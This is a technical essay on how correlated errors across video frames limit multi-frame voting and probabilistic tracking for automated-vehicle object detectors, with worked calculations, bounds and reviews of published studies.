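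Even an exact consistency score would describe only neighboring frames. Suppose one detector misses the same three in ten people throughout a video, while another misses each person in 30% of frames, in runs of 21 frames. The first is 100% consistent and the second 97.1%. These scores are close even though the first detector never finds three in ten people. Tung and colleagues point out that a detector that finds nothing is also perfectly consistent.

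They nevertheless regard consistency as desirable, because engineers can investigate a detector more easily if it always misses the same 5% of objects. That is reasonable for debugging, but at a given miss rate, scattered misses are better for multi-frame voting because a vote can correct only those.

Sharpening and recompressing the images raised Faster R-CNN's average consistency by 5.1 percentage points and improved its accuracy. Since such minor processing changed the output, many of the misses must have been borderline.

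*Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) also found many errors that appear in some video frames but not in similar ones. The study collected 57,897 frames in 3,139 sets, and human experts judged the frames within each set to be similar. The small natural changes within a set reduced the median accuracy of classifiers by 16 percentage points on one video collection and 10 on another. For three detectors, the median loss in mAP was 14 points. If every error had lasted through its whole set, there would have been no loss. These results are evidence against perfect correlation, in which all frames of an object are right or wrong together, but they are compatible with a correlation of 0.5 or even 0.8.

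### Finding errors by comparing frames

Inconsistent detections can reveal misses without human labels. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) runs a tracker on a detector's output. When the tracker predicts a car at some position and the detector finds none, the system records a possible miss. A second program then uses the size, position and overlap of nearby boxes to estimate whether the car is really there or the tracker is wrong. The paper applies the same idea to stereo cameras, where a car detected in the right image should have a match in the left.

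The system was trained on scenes from a video game and tested on KITTI, a set of drives recorded in Germany. With the best detector, it separated real misses from false alarms with an average precision of 0.94. Treating every disagreement between tracker and detector as a miss scored 0.87, so a car that briefly disappears from the detector's output is usually still on the road.

The 0.94 measures how well the system sorts the disagreements it has collected. An object that the detector never finds produces no disagreement, so the figure excludes such objects, a limitation that Ramanagopal and colleagues state. A fleet operator who used the method to estimate how misses are distributed over time would see many short gaps but none of the encounters in which the detector failed throughout.

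They added the recovered cars to the detectors' output and recalculated the F1 score, which combines misses and false detections and is 100% for a perfect detector. The best detector improved from 84.0% to 87.5%, and the other two improved by 4.2 and 0.9 points. Most of the gap to 100% remained. The gap is only a rough measure of persistent misses, because some of it comes from false detections or mistakes by the system itself.

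The system also found errors that cluster by place. On drives through Oxford, several intersections had about twice as many suspected misses per frame as similar-looking ones. One would expect this if some fixed feature of a location made detection harder.

*TRIM* (2026), a more recent monitor, tries to predict when a lidar detector is missing something by using the detector's internal signals instead of comparing its outputs. At a setting that catches 95% of failures, the single-frame version raises a false alarm in 82.6% of the cases without a failure, and the eight-frame version does so in 77.4%. Eight independent frames should reduce false alarms much more, so the small gain suggests that consecutive frames contain largely the same information. This evidence is indirect at best, because the monitor may also make poor use of the extra frames.

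### When an error counts as persistent

How long an error must last to matter depends on the automated vehicle. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, those 14 misses would take 1.4 seconds.

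In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) treat a false detection or a miss as persistent if it affects a given part of the image in at least 10 of 15 frames, which allows for short interruptions. At 30 frames a second, fifteen frames last half a second, which they take as the critical time for reacting to a false target. The rule also covers errors that move a short distance across the image.

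The team studied damaged computer memory by fixing one bit permanently at 1 in each trial and running the detector YOLOv3 on the same 126-frame driving video. They ran 1,000 trials on the network's stored parameters and another 1,000 on its intermediate results. After adjusting for untested bits, they estimated that 3% of faults in the parameters and 1.8% of faults in the intermediate results cause persistent phantom objects. Persistent misses were much less common. The worst faults were in the most significant bit of a parameter. They produced a persistent phantom in 96% of cases, and it covered more than 81% of the image on average.

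These percentages describe errors after a hardware fault, so they do not estimate how often a healthy detector makes persistent errors. The study does show a cause of error that persists however the scene changes. The damaged bit affects every frame until someone repairs the hardware, so a vote over more frames from the same computer would still include its effects.

The 10-in-15 criterion could also be applied to ordinary misses if the results are compared with what chance would produce. A detector that independently misses an object in 10% of frames will miss it in at least 10 of 15 frames about twice in ten million windows. At a miss rate of 30%, this happens about once in 270 windows. Repeated cases are therefore strong evidence of correlation for a good detector but much weaker evidence for a poor one.

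### Long errors in recorded driving

Some errors on real roads last far longer than half a second. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) examined three detection systems on two public collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. In one Argoverse scene, BEVFusion, a detector that combines lidar and cameras, went about 16 seconds without a detection matching a vehicle almost directly ahead. The error began while the car was approaching the vehicle and continued as both slowed to a stop. In a nuScenes scene, the same system missed a vehicle ahead in its lane for 38 frames, or 19 seconds, as nuScenes has two labeled frames per second. Another system reported a phantom object about 20 meters ahead for 19 seconds.

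The nuScenes recordings last only 20 seconds, and two of these errors filled almost the entire scene. They might have lasted much longer if the recording had continued, so a fair estimate of run lengths would have to treat their observed durations as lower limits.

Some of the long misses in the study may be errors in position rather than failures to detect the vehicle. Kaul and colleagues count an object as missed if the center of the nearest available detection is more than 2 meters from the true center. They note that a vehicle placed 2.1 meters off would count as a miss, although a real driving system might cope with the error. They also chose the scenes to illustrate their measures of braking effort, so the examples show that very long errors occur but not how often.

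On Argoverse 2, which has ten labeled frames a second, the team also found many brief phantoms. The sparser nuScenes labels would hide most of these, so a run-length statistic from nuScenes alone would make errors look more persistent than they are.

*Following the Flow* (2026) reports the longest series of consecutive misses for each object and the average length of uninterrupted detection. It measures these for small objects seen by event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of complete pictures, so its figures are weak evidence about a car's detector. But any team with labeled video and object identities could easily calculate the same two statistics.

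### Error models fitted to recorded data

Simulation engineers measure how errors persist so that their virtual cars make realistic mistakes. In the clearest example, Piazzoni and colleagues fitted a Markov chain to the nuScenes drives for each combination of zone and visibility. Many combinations contained few objects, so the team also used information from neighboring combinations to fit each chain. Each chain describes the complete perception software, including any filtering over time, not just the neural network.

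Piazzoni and colleagues accept a detection as a match if it lies within 10 meters of the object, while Kaul and colleagues allow only 2 meters on the same drives. If the software places a vehicle 5 meters off for ten seconds, Kaul and colleagues count a long miss. Piazzoni and colleagues instead record a position error, and these errors were decisive in their simulations. With only a front camera, the virtual car came within 1 meter of a pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, compared with none with lidar. The camera system had detected the pedestrian about as often as the others but had put the person in the wrong place.

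A Markov chain also forces run lengths to follow a geometric distribution as long as an object stays in the same zone with the same visibility. Mao and colleagues found that this distribution underestimates the longest delays. Separate chains for distant and hidden objects should capture some of the difficult cases, but not a vehicle that is hard to detect because of its color or shape, since it has the same probabilities in the model as any other vehicle in that zone.

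More flexible models can account for errors from further back in time. According to Piazzoni and colleagues, Mitra and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, on the errors in a camera system's boxes in KITTI. Two other groups modeled errors in the position and size of objects over time, one with a more elaborate model related to the Markov chain and the other with a recurrent network. Both used the same private recordings, so outsiders cannot check how long the errors in them last.

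## What voting gains when errors are correlated

How often a vote fails depends on the per-frame miss rate, the number of frames, the number of detections required, and how the misses cluster. If the misses are independent, the first three are enough to calculate the failure rate.

### The vote with independent frames

A K-of-N vote fails once the number of misses reaches m = N − K + 1, so a 6-of-10 vote fails at five misses. If the frames are independent, any particular sequence of j misses and N − j hits has probability pʲ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ. There are C(N, j) = N! / (j!(N − j)!) such sequences. Adding up every number of misses that defeats the vote gives the binomial formula:

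P(vote fails) = Σ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j from m to N

With p at 10%, a 6-of-10 vote fails in 0.16% of cases, about 60 times less often than a single frame. The failure rate falls roughly exponentially as the window grows. In *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, Gasparin and Ramdas (2024) use Hoeffding's inequality to give an upper bound of exp(−2N(½ − p)²) on the failure rate of a majority vote. At p = 10%, each additional frame multiplies this bound by 0.73.

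A vote on an object's class can be correct even when most frames are wrong. If a network classifies a sign correctly in 40% of frames and its errors are spread over many other classes, the correct class will usually still get the most votes. Aeeneh, Zlatanov and Yu (2023), in *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification*, prove that with independent voters the error of such a vote either shrinks or grows exponentially as voters are added. It grows when one wrong class is more common than the correct one.

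### How many independent frames the correlated ones are worth

Let Xᵢ be 1 if the detector misses the object in frame i and 0 otherwise. Each Xᵢ has variance p(1 − p). If every pair of frames has the same correlation ρ, every pair has covariance ρp(1 − p). The number of misses, M, is the sum of the Xᵢ, and its variance is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances (each pair counts twice):

Var(M) = N p(1 − p) + N(N − 1) ρ p(1 − p) = N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

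Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of missed frames. For n independent frames that variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of frames, the number of independent frames that would estimate the miss rate just as precisely:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For large N, the denominator grows nearly in proportion to the numerator, so N_eff approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.25, the ceiling is 4. Ten frames are then equivalent to 3.1 independent ones, and a hundred frames to 3.9. The simple mixture that reproduces the traffic-sign vote of Groß and colleagues has a ρ of about 0.45, so their ten images are equivalent to about two independent ones.

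Survey statisticians call this Kish's formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. The same arithmetic applies to video frames.

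Correlation can also be negative. According to *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014), an equal correlation among N variables cannot fall below −1/(N − 1), because the variance of their sum would then be negative. At that limit, the number of misses never varies. For example, if a camera catches a pulsing LED lamp dark in every second frame, any ten consecutive frames contain exactly five misses, and the correlation averaged over all pairs of frames is at the limit. A 5-of-10 vote always accepts this lamp, but a 6-of-10 vote never does.

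### One correlation, many failure rates

N_eff describes how precisely the miss rate can be estimated from a set of frames, but it does not determine the chance of a long run of errors. It is therefore wrong to treat ten frames with an N_eff of 3.1 as about three independent frames and calculate the chance of missing an object in all ten as 0.1³·¹, or about 0.08%.

The three detectors below each have a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.25 between misses in any two frames of the same sign. Conditional on the sign, misses in different frames are independent.

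| Detector | Ten misses in ten frames | 6-of-10 vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 31% of signs in 32.5% of frames, the others never | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.0% |
| Misses 10% of signs in 55% of frames, the others in 5% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.4% |
| Misses 2.7% of signs always, the others in 7.5% of frames | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The chance of ten misses differs by a factor of nearly 7,000 across the three detectors. For a sign with miss rate q, the chance of two misses is q² and the chance of ten is q¹⁰. For a given average miss rate p, the correlation ρ depends only on the average of q² over all signs. The chance of ten misses depends on the average of q¹⁰, which comes almost entirely from the few signs with the highest miss rates. The detector with the highest chance of ten misses is also the best of the three in a 6-of-10 vote, so an engineer could not choose between them from a test report that gave only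 p and ρ.

The same problem arises in the theory of elections. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews a 2010 result by Kaniovski that voters' accuracy and pairwise correlation do not together determine how often the majority is right. Kaniovski therefore calculates the best and worst cases compatible with both figures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already called it "questionable" that one correlation coefficient could capture how several versions of a program fail together.

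### Long encounters

If misses follow a Markov chain, the chance of missing the object in all N frames is p × aᴺ⁻¹, where p is the chance of a miss in any one frame and a is the chance that another miss follows a miss. If p is 10% and a is 90%, the chance of missing it in all ten of ten frames is 3.9%, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ if errors were independent. For a hundred frames, it is about three in a million. The chance still falls exponentially, but each extra frame reduces it by only 10%, so reducing it tenfold takes about 22 more frames, compared with one more frame if errors were independent.

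In this model, N_eff grows without limit as frames are added, because errors in frames far apart are almost uncorrelated. In a long encounter it approaches N(1 − λ)/(1 + λ), where λ is the correlation between errors in neighboring frames. Here λ is 0.89, so 17 frames are worth about one independent frame.

A mixture behaves differently if it contains objects that the detector always misses. If these make up a fraction h of all objects, and the detector misses the others in a fraction q₂ of frames, the chance of missing an object in all N frames is h + (1 − h)q₂ᴺ, which never falls below h. The third detector in the table above fails to find 2.7% of signs in ten frames, and would still fail to find them with ten thousand frames.

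As the window grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches a different limit, the share of objects that the detector misses in more than half the frames. Eckhardt and Lee derived this limit for programs that separate teams write to the same specification, where some inputs are harder than others for every team. Here, frames correspond to programs and encounters to inputs. The vote's failure rate is the binomial formula averaged over the miss rates of all objects. As N grows, the vote becomes certain to accept objects missed in less than half the frames and to reject those missed in more than half.

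For the detector that misses one faded sign in ten in 55% of frames, that limit is 10%, no better than a single frame. The vote does better on the way there:

| Frames in the majority vote | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 101 | very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote fails | 10% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 6.1% | 8.4% | 10% |

Five frames are enough to remove nearly all errors on the clean signs. Adding more mainly makes it more certain that the vote on the faded sign will be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee construct a similar case in which seven program versions work better than any other number. They also prove that a majority vote fails less often, on average, than a single version if no input causes more than half the programs to fail. The gain can still be far smaller than it would be if failures were independent. In their main example, which is hypothetical, no input causes more than a tenth of the programs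 to fail. Voting among five versions reduces failures about a hundredfold, but would reduce them by a factor of more than 100,000 if failures were independent.

A vehicle usually repeats a short vote with every new frame instead of waiting for one long vote, and this helps with borderline objects. A 6-of-10 vote rejects the faded sign 74% of the time. Over a hundred frames, the chance that it rejects the sign in all ten separate windows is under 5%, and overlapping windows give the sign more chances to pass. Repetition does not help with a sign that the detector never finds, and a borderline sign may pass the vote too late to be useful.

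### Faster cameras

Suppose the misses come from a condition that lasts one second on average and can end at any moment, such as glare on a winding road. The miss rate is again 10%, and the vehicle has two seconds to find the object.

| Frames per second | Frames in two seconds | Effective number | Chance of missing all, if independent | Actual chance of missing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1.84 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7% |
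| 10 | 20 | 1.85 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5% |
| 30 | 60 | 1.86 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 1.4% |

The additional frames fall between existing ones and mostly show the same glare. No frame rate could reduce the chance of missing the object completely below 1.35%, the probability that the glare covers the full two seconds. Spreading twenty frames over four seconds helps much more, reducing that chance to 0.23%, but a car that must brake may not have four seconds.

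The chance that one miss follows another also depends on the frame rate. In this example, it is 82% at five frames a second and 97% at thirty. A value of *a* from one camera therefore can't be used for a camera with a different frame rate without converting it to seconds.

A higher frame rate helps against image noise, which changes with every exposure. How much it helps overall depends on the mix of causes behind the errors.

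### Bounds that need no independence

However the errors are correlated, the chance that the detector misses an object in all N frames is at most p, because to do so it must also miss the object in the first frame. The chance equals p when the detector always misses some objects and never misses the others.

The same argument works for every frame, so the chance of missing the object in all of them is at most the lowest single-frame miss rate. If the miss rate falls from 50% at long range to 2% close up, the chance of missing the object throughout the approach is at most 2%, whatever the correlation. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which deals with systems built from several AI components, proves by construction that limits of this kind cannot be tightened without knowing more than the individual rates.

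For a vote, one can count misses. N frames contain Np misses on average. If the vote fails in a share F of encounters, each of these contributes at least m misses, so F × m cannot exceed Np:

P(at least m misses in N frames) ≤ Np / m

This is Markov's inequality, which Gasparin and Ramdas use in the same way. For a 6-of-10 vote with p = 10%, it allows a failure rate of up to 20%, twice that of a single frame. The vote reaches this bound if a fifth of encounters contain exactly five misses and the others contain none, because five misses are just enough to make the vote fail. The average correlation is then only 0.38. With a correlation of 1, the vote would fail just 10% of the time, so perfect correlation is not the worst case.

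Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, regard such cases as pathological and rare. They prove that a majority vote is never worse than its average member if a condition they call competence holds, which roughly means that narrow majorities are right at least as often as they are wrong. The condition held in all their experiments, but their voters were different models judging the same input. When the voters are frames, pulsing lamps are a realistic counterexample. If a fifth of traffic lights appear dark in every second frame and the detector never misses the others, the single-frame miss rate is 10%, but a 6-of-10 vote rejects all the pulsing lights, which are 20% of the total. Lowering K to five would remove the problem, but an engineer would first have to know about the pulsing.

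Since m = N − K + 1, the bound is lowest for K = 1, where it equals p. A safety argument based only on the per-frame miss rate therefore cannot show that voting reduces misses. Showing that also requires evidence about how errors in different frames are related.

### Juries that see the same evidence

The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known theorem about majority votes in 1785. If jurors are independent and each is right with the same probability, above one half, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the jury and approaches one. The proof uses the same binomial formula, with jurors in place of frames.

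The usual objection to jury theorems, that votes may not be independent, also applies to voting across frames. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it a tempting mistake to assume that votes are statistically independent because no voter influences another. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses. Similarly, a detector without memory processes each frame separately, but its errors can still be correlated because successive frames show the same faded paint.

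Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have voted for acquittal. The observer would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote for acquittal too. In their model, as the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and extra jurors only reduce mistakes in interpreting it. They define misleading evidence by what an ideal observer would conclude from it. For a detector, the definition has to depend on the output of the particular network, because the network may consistently misclassify images that are clear to a person.

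Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes in 1992. He gives a minimum probability of a correct majority that requires only the average accuracy and the pairwise correlations, which Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state as a formula. Rewritten for frames, the bound is:

P(majority vote fails) ≤ v / (v + (½ − p)²), where v = p(1 − p) / N_eff

*How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent bound for ensembles of classifiers. With p = 10% and ρ = 0.25, the bound on the vote's failure rate is 15% for ten frames and stays above 12% however long the window is. This is conservative, since the three detectors with this correlation fail in 2.7% to 7.4% of 6-of-10 votes. The bound guarantees that the vote beats a single frame only if N_eff exceeds ((1 − p)/(½ − p))², or about 5.1 frames at this miss rate.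 Even with unlimited frames, N_eff can be that high only if ρ is below 0.2.

As the number of frames grows, the bound approaches zero only if N_eff grows without limit. This happens when the average correlation over all pairs of frames approaches zero, as in a Markov chain. Braha and de Aguiar describe a comparable result by Pivato for large electorates, in which majorities become reliable if the average covariance between voters shrinks as the population grows. In a mixture of easy and hard objects, the average correlation stays the same as frames are added.

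Condorcet's conclusion usually still fails when the shared causes are held fixed, and *Jury Theorems* explains why. The votes become independent only if the fixed conditions include everything the jurors share, but some of those conditions will be so misleading that each juror is more often wrong than right. With the sign, its paint and the light fixed, the frames may well be independent. But the detector is wrong about the faded sign 55% of the time, so adding frames makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

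### Brief errors, false detections and the choice of K

A vote can remove brief errors completely, even if they are not independent. A K-of-N vote never rejects an object as long as no N consecutive frames contain more than N − K misses. A 6-of-10 vote therefore tolerates runs of up to four misses, provided that at least six hits separate one run from the next. Four frames last 0.4 seconds at ten frames a second but only 0.13 seconds at thirty, so a faster camera needs a window of more frames to tolerate a gap of the same duration.

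*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) reports large gains from checking detections over several frames. The false-alarm rate for fire and smoke fell from 52% to 4%, and the share of license plates read without error rose from 66.7% to 81.8%. It is hard to say how much of this came from voting, because the fire alarm also passes through a cascade of other filters, and the plate reader also sharpens and enlarges the images. Clouds, steam and gray surfaces were among the causes of false fire alarms, and these can stay in view for a long time, so the other filters probably account for much of the reduction in false alarms.

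The effect of correlation depends strongly on K. The table compares four detectors that all miss 10% of frames. The second has temporary error states, and a miss has a 32.5% chance of being followed by another.

| Vote | Independent misses | Temporary error states | One sign in ten missed in 55% of frames, others in 5% | One sign in ten always missed, others never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10% |
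| 3 of 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.16% | 1.4% | 7.4% | 10% |
| 8 of 10 | 7.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 10% |

Correlation affects a 1-of-10 vote far more than an 8-of-10 vote. If the vote required all ten frames, correlation would help. The vote would fail 65% of the time with independent misses, but 46% of the time with the detector with the faded sign, because that detector's misses are concentrated on fewer signs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* describes the same reversal, in which positive correlation makes it more likely that all the parts fail together and less likely that at least one fails.

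These figures favor a low K, but a low K lets false detections through. Suppose the detector reports a false object in 5% of frames on average across places beside the road. These reports may be scattered at random, or 1% of places may produce one in every frame, perhaps because of how poles are arranged there, while the other places produce one in about 4% of frames.

| Vote | False object accepted, scattered reports | False object accepted, 1% of places persistent |
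|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% | 34% |
| 3 of 10 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 6 of 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0% |
| 8 of 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0% |

If both kinds of error were independent from frame to frame, a 5-of-10 vote would miss a real object in 0.015% of cases and accept a false one in 0.006%. With the faded sign and the persistent places, the same vote misses 5% of signs and accepts a false object at 1% of places. Raising K from three to six would then reduce accepted false objects only from 1.6% to 1.0%, while missed signs would rise from 1.0% to 7.4%. An engineer who assumed independence would expect the higher K to remove nearly all false objects with almost no increase in missed signs.

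Repeating the vote gives false objects, as well as real ones, more chances to be accepted. With scattered reports, a 3-of-10 vote accepts a false object at a given place in 1.2% of windows, but the chance of this happening at least once in ten separate windows is about 11%.

A high K also delays the acceptance of new objects. A 6-of-10 vote cannot accept an object before the sixth frame, which comes half a second after the first at ten frames a second. A car at 20 meters a second travels 10 meters in that time. The delay can recur during an encounter. Taherin and colleagues point out that if a tracker deletes an object after one missed frame and then requires several new detections before showing it again, the object disappears from the output for several frames. To avoid this, they require several detections to confirm a new object but allow up to two consecutive misses for one that the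 detector recently found with high confidence.

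## How a tracker becomes too sure

A tracker can calculate the probability that an object exists and update it with every frame. Unlike a K-of-N vote, which only counts hits, this method can give a strong detection more weight than a weak one. But the usual calculation treats every frame as independent evidence, so a repeated error can push the probability close to 0 or 1 within a few frames.

### Updating the existence probability

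Let r be the probability that a tracked object exists, and P_D the probability that the detector finds it in a given frame if it does. Between frames, the tracker multiplies r by a survival probability just below 1, because the object may have left the scene. If the next frame contains no matching detection, Bayes' theorem gives:

r_new = r (1 − P_D) / (1 − r P_D)

The rule is simpler in terms of the odds, r / (1 − r). A miss multiplies the odds by 1 − P_D, so with a P_D of 95%, each miss divides them by 20. A detection near the predicted position multiplies the odds by roughly P_D × L / F, where L is the density of detections this object would produce at that position and F is the density of false detections there.

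*Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking* (Krejčí, Kost et al., 2025) sets out the standard model behind this update. In this model, the detector finds or misses each object independently, and false detections follow a Poisson process, meaning they appear at random and independently of one another. In practice, many trackers also use the same P_D for every object in every frame.

Using the same factor for each miss is correct only if misses are independent, given that the object exists. The correct factor for a second miss is its probability given the first, which can be far higher than 1 − P_D. Likewise, if something beside the road has just caused a false detection, another is much more likely at that spot than F implies.

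### Three misses of a tracked car

In 2019, Motro and Ghosh calculated how a tracker's belief in a distant black car changes when their lidar detector loses the car for three frames. They assumed that the car's existence probability was 0.999 after a period of steady detection, and that misses are independent and occur in 5% of frames. The three misses multiply the odds that the car exists by 0.05³, which lowers them from 999 to 1 to about 0.12 to 1. The existence probability is then 0.11, although the car is still there.

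They compared this with a model in which misses persist. The car is detectable 95% of the time, and the influence of its current state halves with each later frame. If the detector always finds a detectable car, hits and misses form a Markov chain in which the chance of a miss is 2.5% after a hit and 52.5% after another miss.

| Existence probability | After 1 miss | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
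|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 98.0% | 71.4% | 11.1% | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Persistent misses | 96.1% | 92.9% | 87.3% | 7% |

Motro and Ghosh give 0.875 for the third miss, and the small difference from the table is probably due to rounding. A higher probability makes the tracker more likely to attach the car's next detection to the existing track. If it doesn't attach the detection, it may start a new track and lose its estimate of the car's speed.

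The first miss lowers the probability slightly more in the persistent model, because a steadily detected car is unlikely to disappear suddenly. Motro and Ghosh consider this an advantage. If a car swerves and its detection lands away from the predicted position, the tracker is less likely to treat the car as missed and the detection as something else.

The persistent model is slower to drop a car that really has left, because its existence probability falls below 50% at about the sixth miss instead of the third. The result also depends heavily on the assumed length of a run of misses. Suppose glare hides a car for ten frames on average, and the overall miss rate is still 5%. After ten misses, the correct existence probability is about 67%, but the model with the one-frame half-life gives 7%. A tracker that models persistence can therefore still drop real cars too soon if the engineer has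 not measured how long errors last.

### Four weak detections beside the road

The second example concerns the bicycle, signpost and barrier poles that the same detector repeatedly reported as a vehicle. Its confidence score was about 0.15, which Motro and Ghosh treated as a 15% chance that a detection was real. They assumed that an independent false detection at the same spot would be only a hundredth as likely as a detection from an object there. After four detections, the existence probability is:

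0.15⁴ / (0.15⁴ + 0.01³) = 0.998

The same formula gives 13% after one detection, 69% after two and 97% after three. Each additional detection multiplies the odds by 15, even though the detector's confidence in each one is only 15%. The tracker becomes almost certain because it assumes that false detections are independent, which would make four in one place very unlikely.

If the poles cause all four detections, there is no coincidence. In the extreme case, the later detections add no new information, and the probability should stay near 15%. The product rule for combining uncertainties fails for the same reason.

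### A hidden state and a class for false objects

Motro and Ghosh proposed a separate remedy for each kind of error. For misses, their tracker keeps a probability d that each object is in the hidden "detectable" state. A detection raises d to 1, and a miss lowers it:

d_new = d (1 − P_D) / (1 − d P_D)

This has the same form as the existence update, so a miss can now mean either that the object has gone or that the detector temporarily cannot find it. If the hidden state in each frame does not depend on its value in the previous frame, the model reduces to the standard one with independent misses.

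The model for false detections tracks the false objects too. Each new track has some probability of being genuine and some of being false. When the poles produce another detection, the tracker can assign it to the existing false object instead of treating it as a new coincidence. If false objects never survive to the next frame, this model also reduces to the standard one.

The tracker still needs a way to tell genuine objects from false ones. Motro and Ghosh did this by giving false objects a lower survival probability when they move or when the viewing angle changes. Suppose a genuine object has a 99% chance of surviving each frame as the view changes, and a false one has a 70% chance. If an object survives three more frames, its probability of being genuine then rises from 15% to 33%, which is much slower than the rise from 13% to 99.8%. In another scene, the detector gave low scores to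 a real car, but the tracker soon estimated that it was moving at more than 6 meters a second and raised the probability that it was genuine.

These assumptions work less well for a stationary car straight ahead, because the viewing angle hardly changes as the automated vehicle approaches. The tracker would have to rely mainly on the detector's scores, which can also repeat an error. If it started from even odds and treated four scores of 0.15 as independent evidence, it would calculate only a 0.1% chance that the car was real. Tracking false objects removes one independence assumption, but a designer could easily bring it back by treating the scores as independent.

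Motro and Ghosh knew of no earlier probabilistic tracker that had modeled correlated detections, but a closely related framework already existed. In *Multiple Object Tracking in Unknown Backgrounds with Labeled Random Finite Sets* (2017), Punchihewa, Vo and colleagues gave each object a mode that has its own detection probability and can follow a Markov chain. A "detectable" state is a special case of such a mode. They used the framework to learn the detection probability and the rate of false detections during tracking, which works only if both change slowly compared with the frame rate.

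### Results on 281 vehicles

Motro and Ghosh tested their tracker on ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles and 8,307 labeled positions. They used three detectors: Point-RCNN, a leading neural network for lidar at the time; VoxelJones, a simpler lidar detector of their own; and MonoGRNet, a camera network, which they combined with data from six of the lidar's 64 lasers. The scores below are multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which starts at 100 and subtracts misses, false reports and identity mix-ups as a percentage of the labeled positions.

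| Detector | Full tracker | Without the "detectable" state | Without the false-object class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | 86.6 | 86.4 | 81.4 |
| VoxelJones | 74.7 | 73.4 | 60.6 |
| MonoGRNet and sparse lidar | 46.5 | 45.7 | 33.4 |

The false-object class made a large difference with every detector. Without it, the tracker with Point-RCNN scored lower than AB3DMOT, a simple rule-based tracker that reached 82.5 with the same detector. The camera network alone scored 42.6, and adding the sparse lidar made tracking better with the false-object class but worse without it. The lidar repeatedly detected objects that were not vehicles, and the tracker without the class often matched those detections to vehicles that the camera had found.

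The "detectable" state added only 0.2 points with Point-RCNN, or about 17 errors among the 8,307 labeled positions. Because errors cluster, a single vehicle could account for all of them. The gains of 1.3 and 0.8 points with the weaker detectors are larger but still modest.

The experiment is weak evidence that persistent misses are rare or harmless. Motro and Ghosh point out that their tracker already accounted for occlusion separately, which removes one major cause of persistent misses. The false-object class also let the tracker use low-confidence detections safely, so fewer objects went undetected. The 0.2 points therefore measure only what the hidden state adds after these other improvements.

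MOTA is also a poor measure of overconfidence because it scores a list of reported vehicles and ignores their existence probabilities. If a tracker reports every vehicle with a probability above 0.1, the black car is on the list whether its probability is 0.11 or 0.875. A safety argument that uses the probability itself would need a test of whether about one in a thousand objects with an existence probability of 0.999 turns out not to exist. Motro and Ghosh did not report such a test.

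### Objects without a first detection

A vehicle that the detector never finds counts as missed with or without the "detectable" state, so it doesn't affect the difference between the two scores. The state can help keep an existing track through a gap in detections, but a new track still requires a detection. Motro and Ghosh write that misses "cannot be 'fixed' by a tracker", which can only handle known objects correctly while they are undetected.

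Some trackers estimate how many objects they have yet to discover. *Hybrid Poisson and multi-Bernoulli filters* (2012) explains that one part of such a tracker represents objects it has never detected. The expected number of these objects is higher in an area that a radar has not observed for a long time. Motro and Ghosh divided the ground into squares 3 meters wide and estimated the rate at which undetected vehicles might emerge from each.

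A tracker that assumes missed detections are independent can greatly underestimate how many vehicles are present. Suppose a stretch of road contains an average of 0.01 vehicles before the first frame, and the probability of detecting a vehicle in each frame, P_D, is 95%. Ten frames without a detection reduce the expected number to 0.01 × 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. But if the detector can never detect 1% of vehicles, the expected number cannot fall below 10⁻⁴, however many frames pass without a detection. The tracker's estimate would be too low by a factor of about 100 billion.

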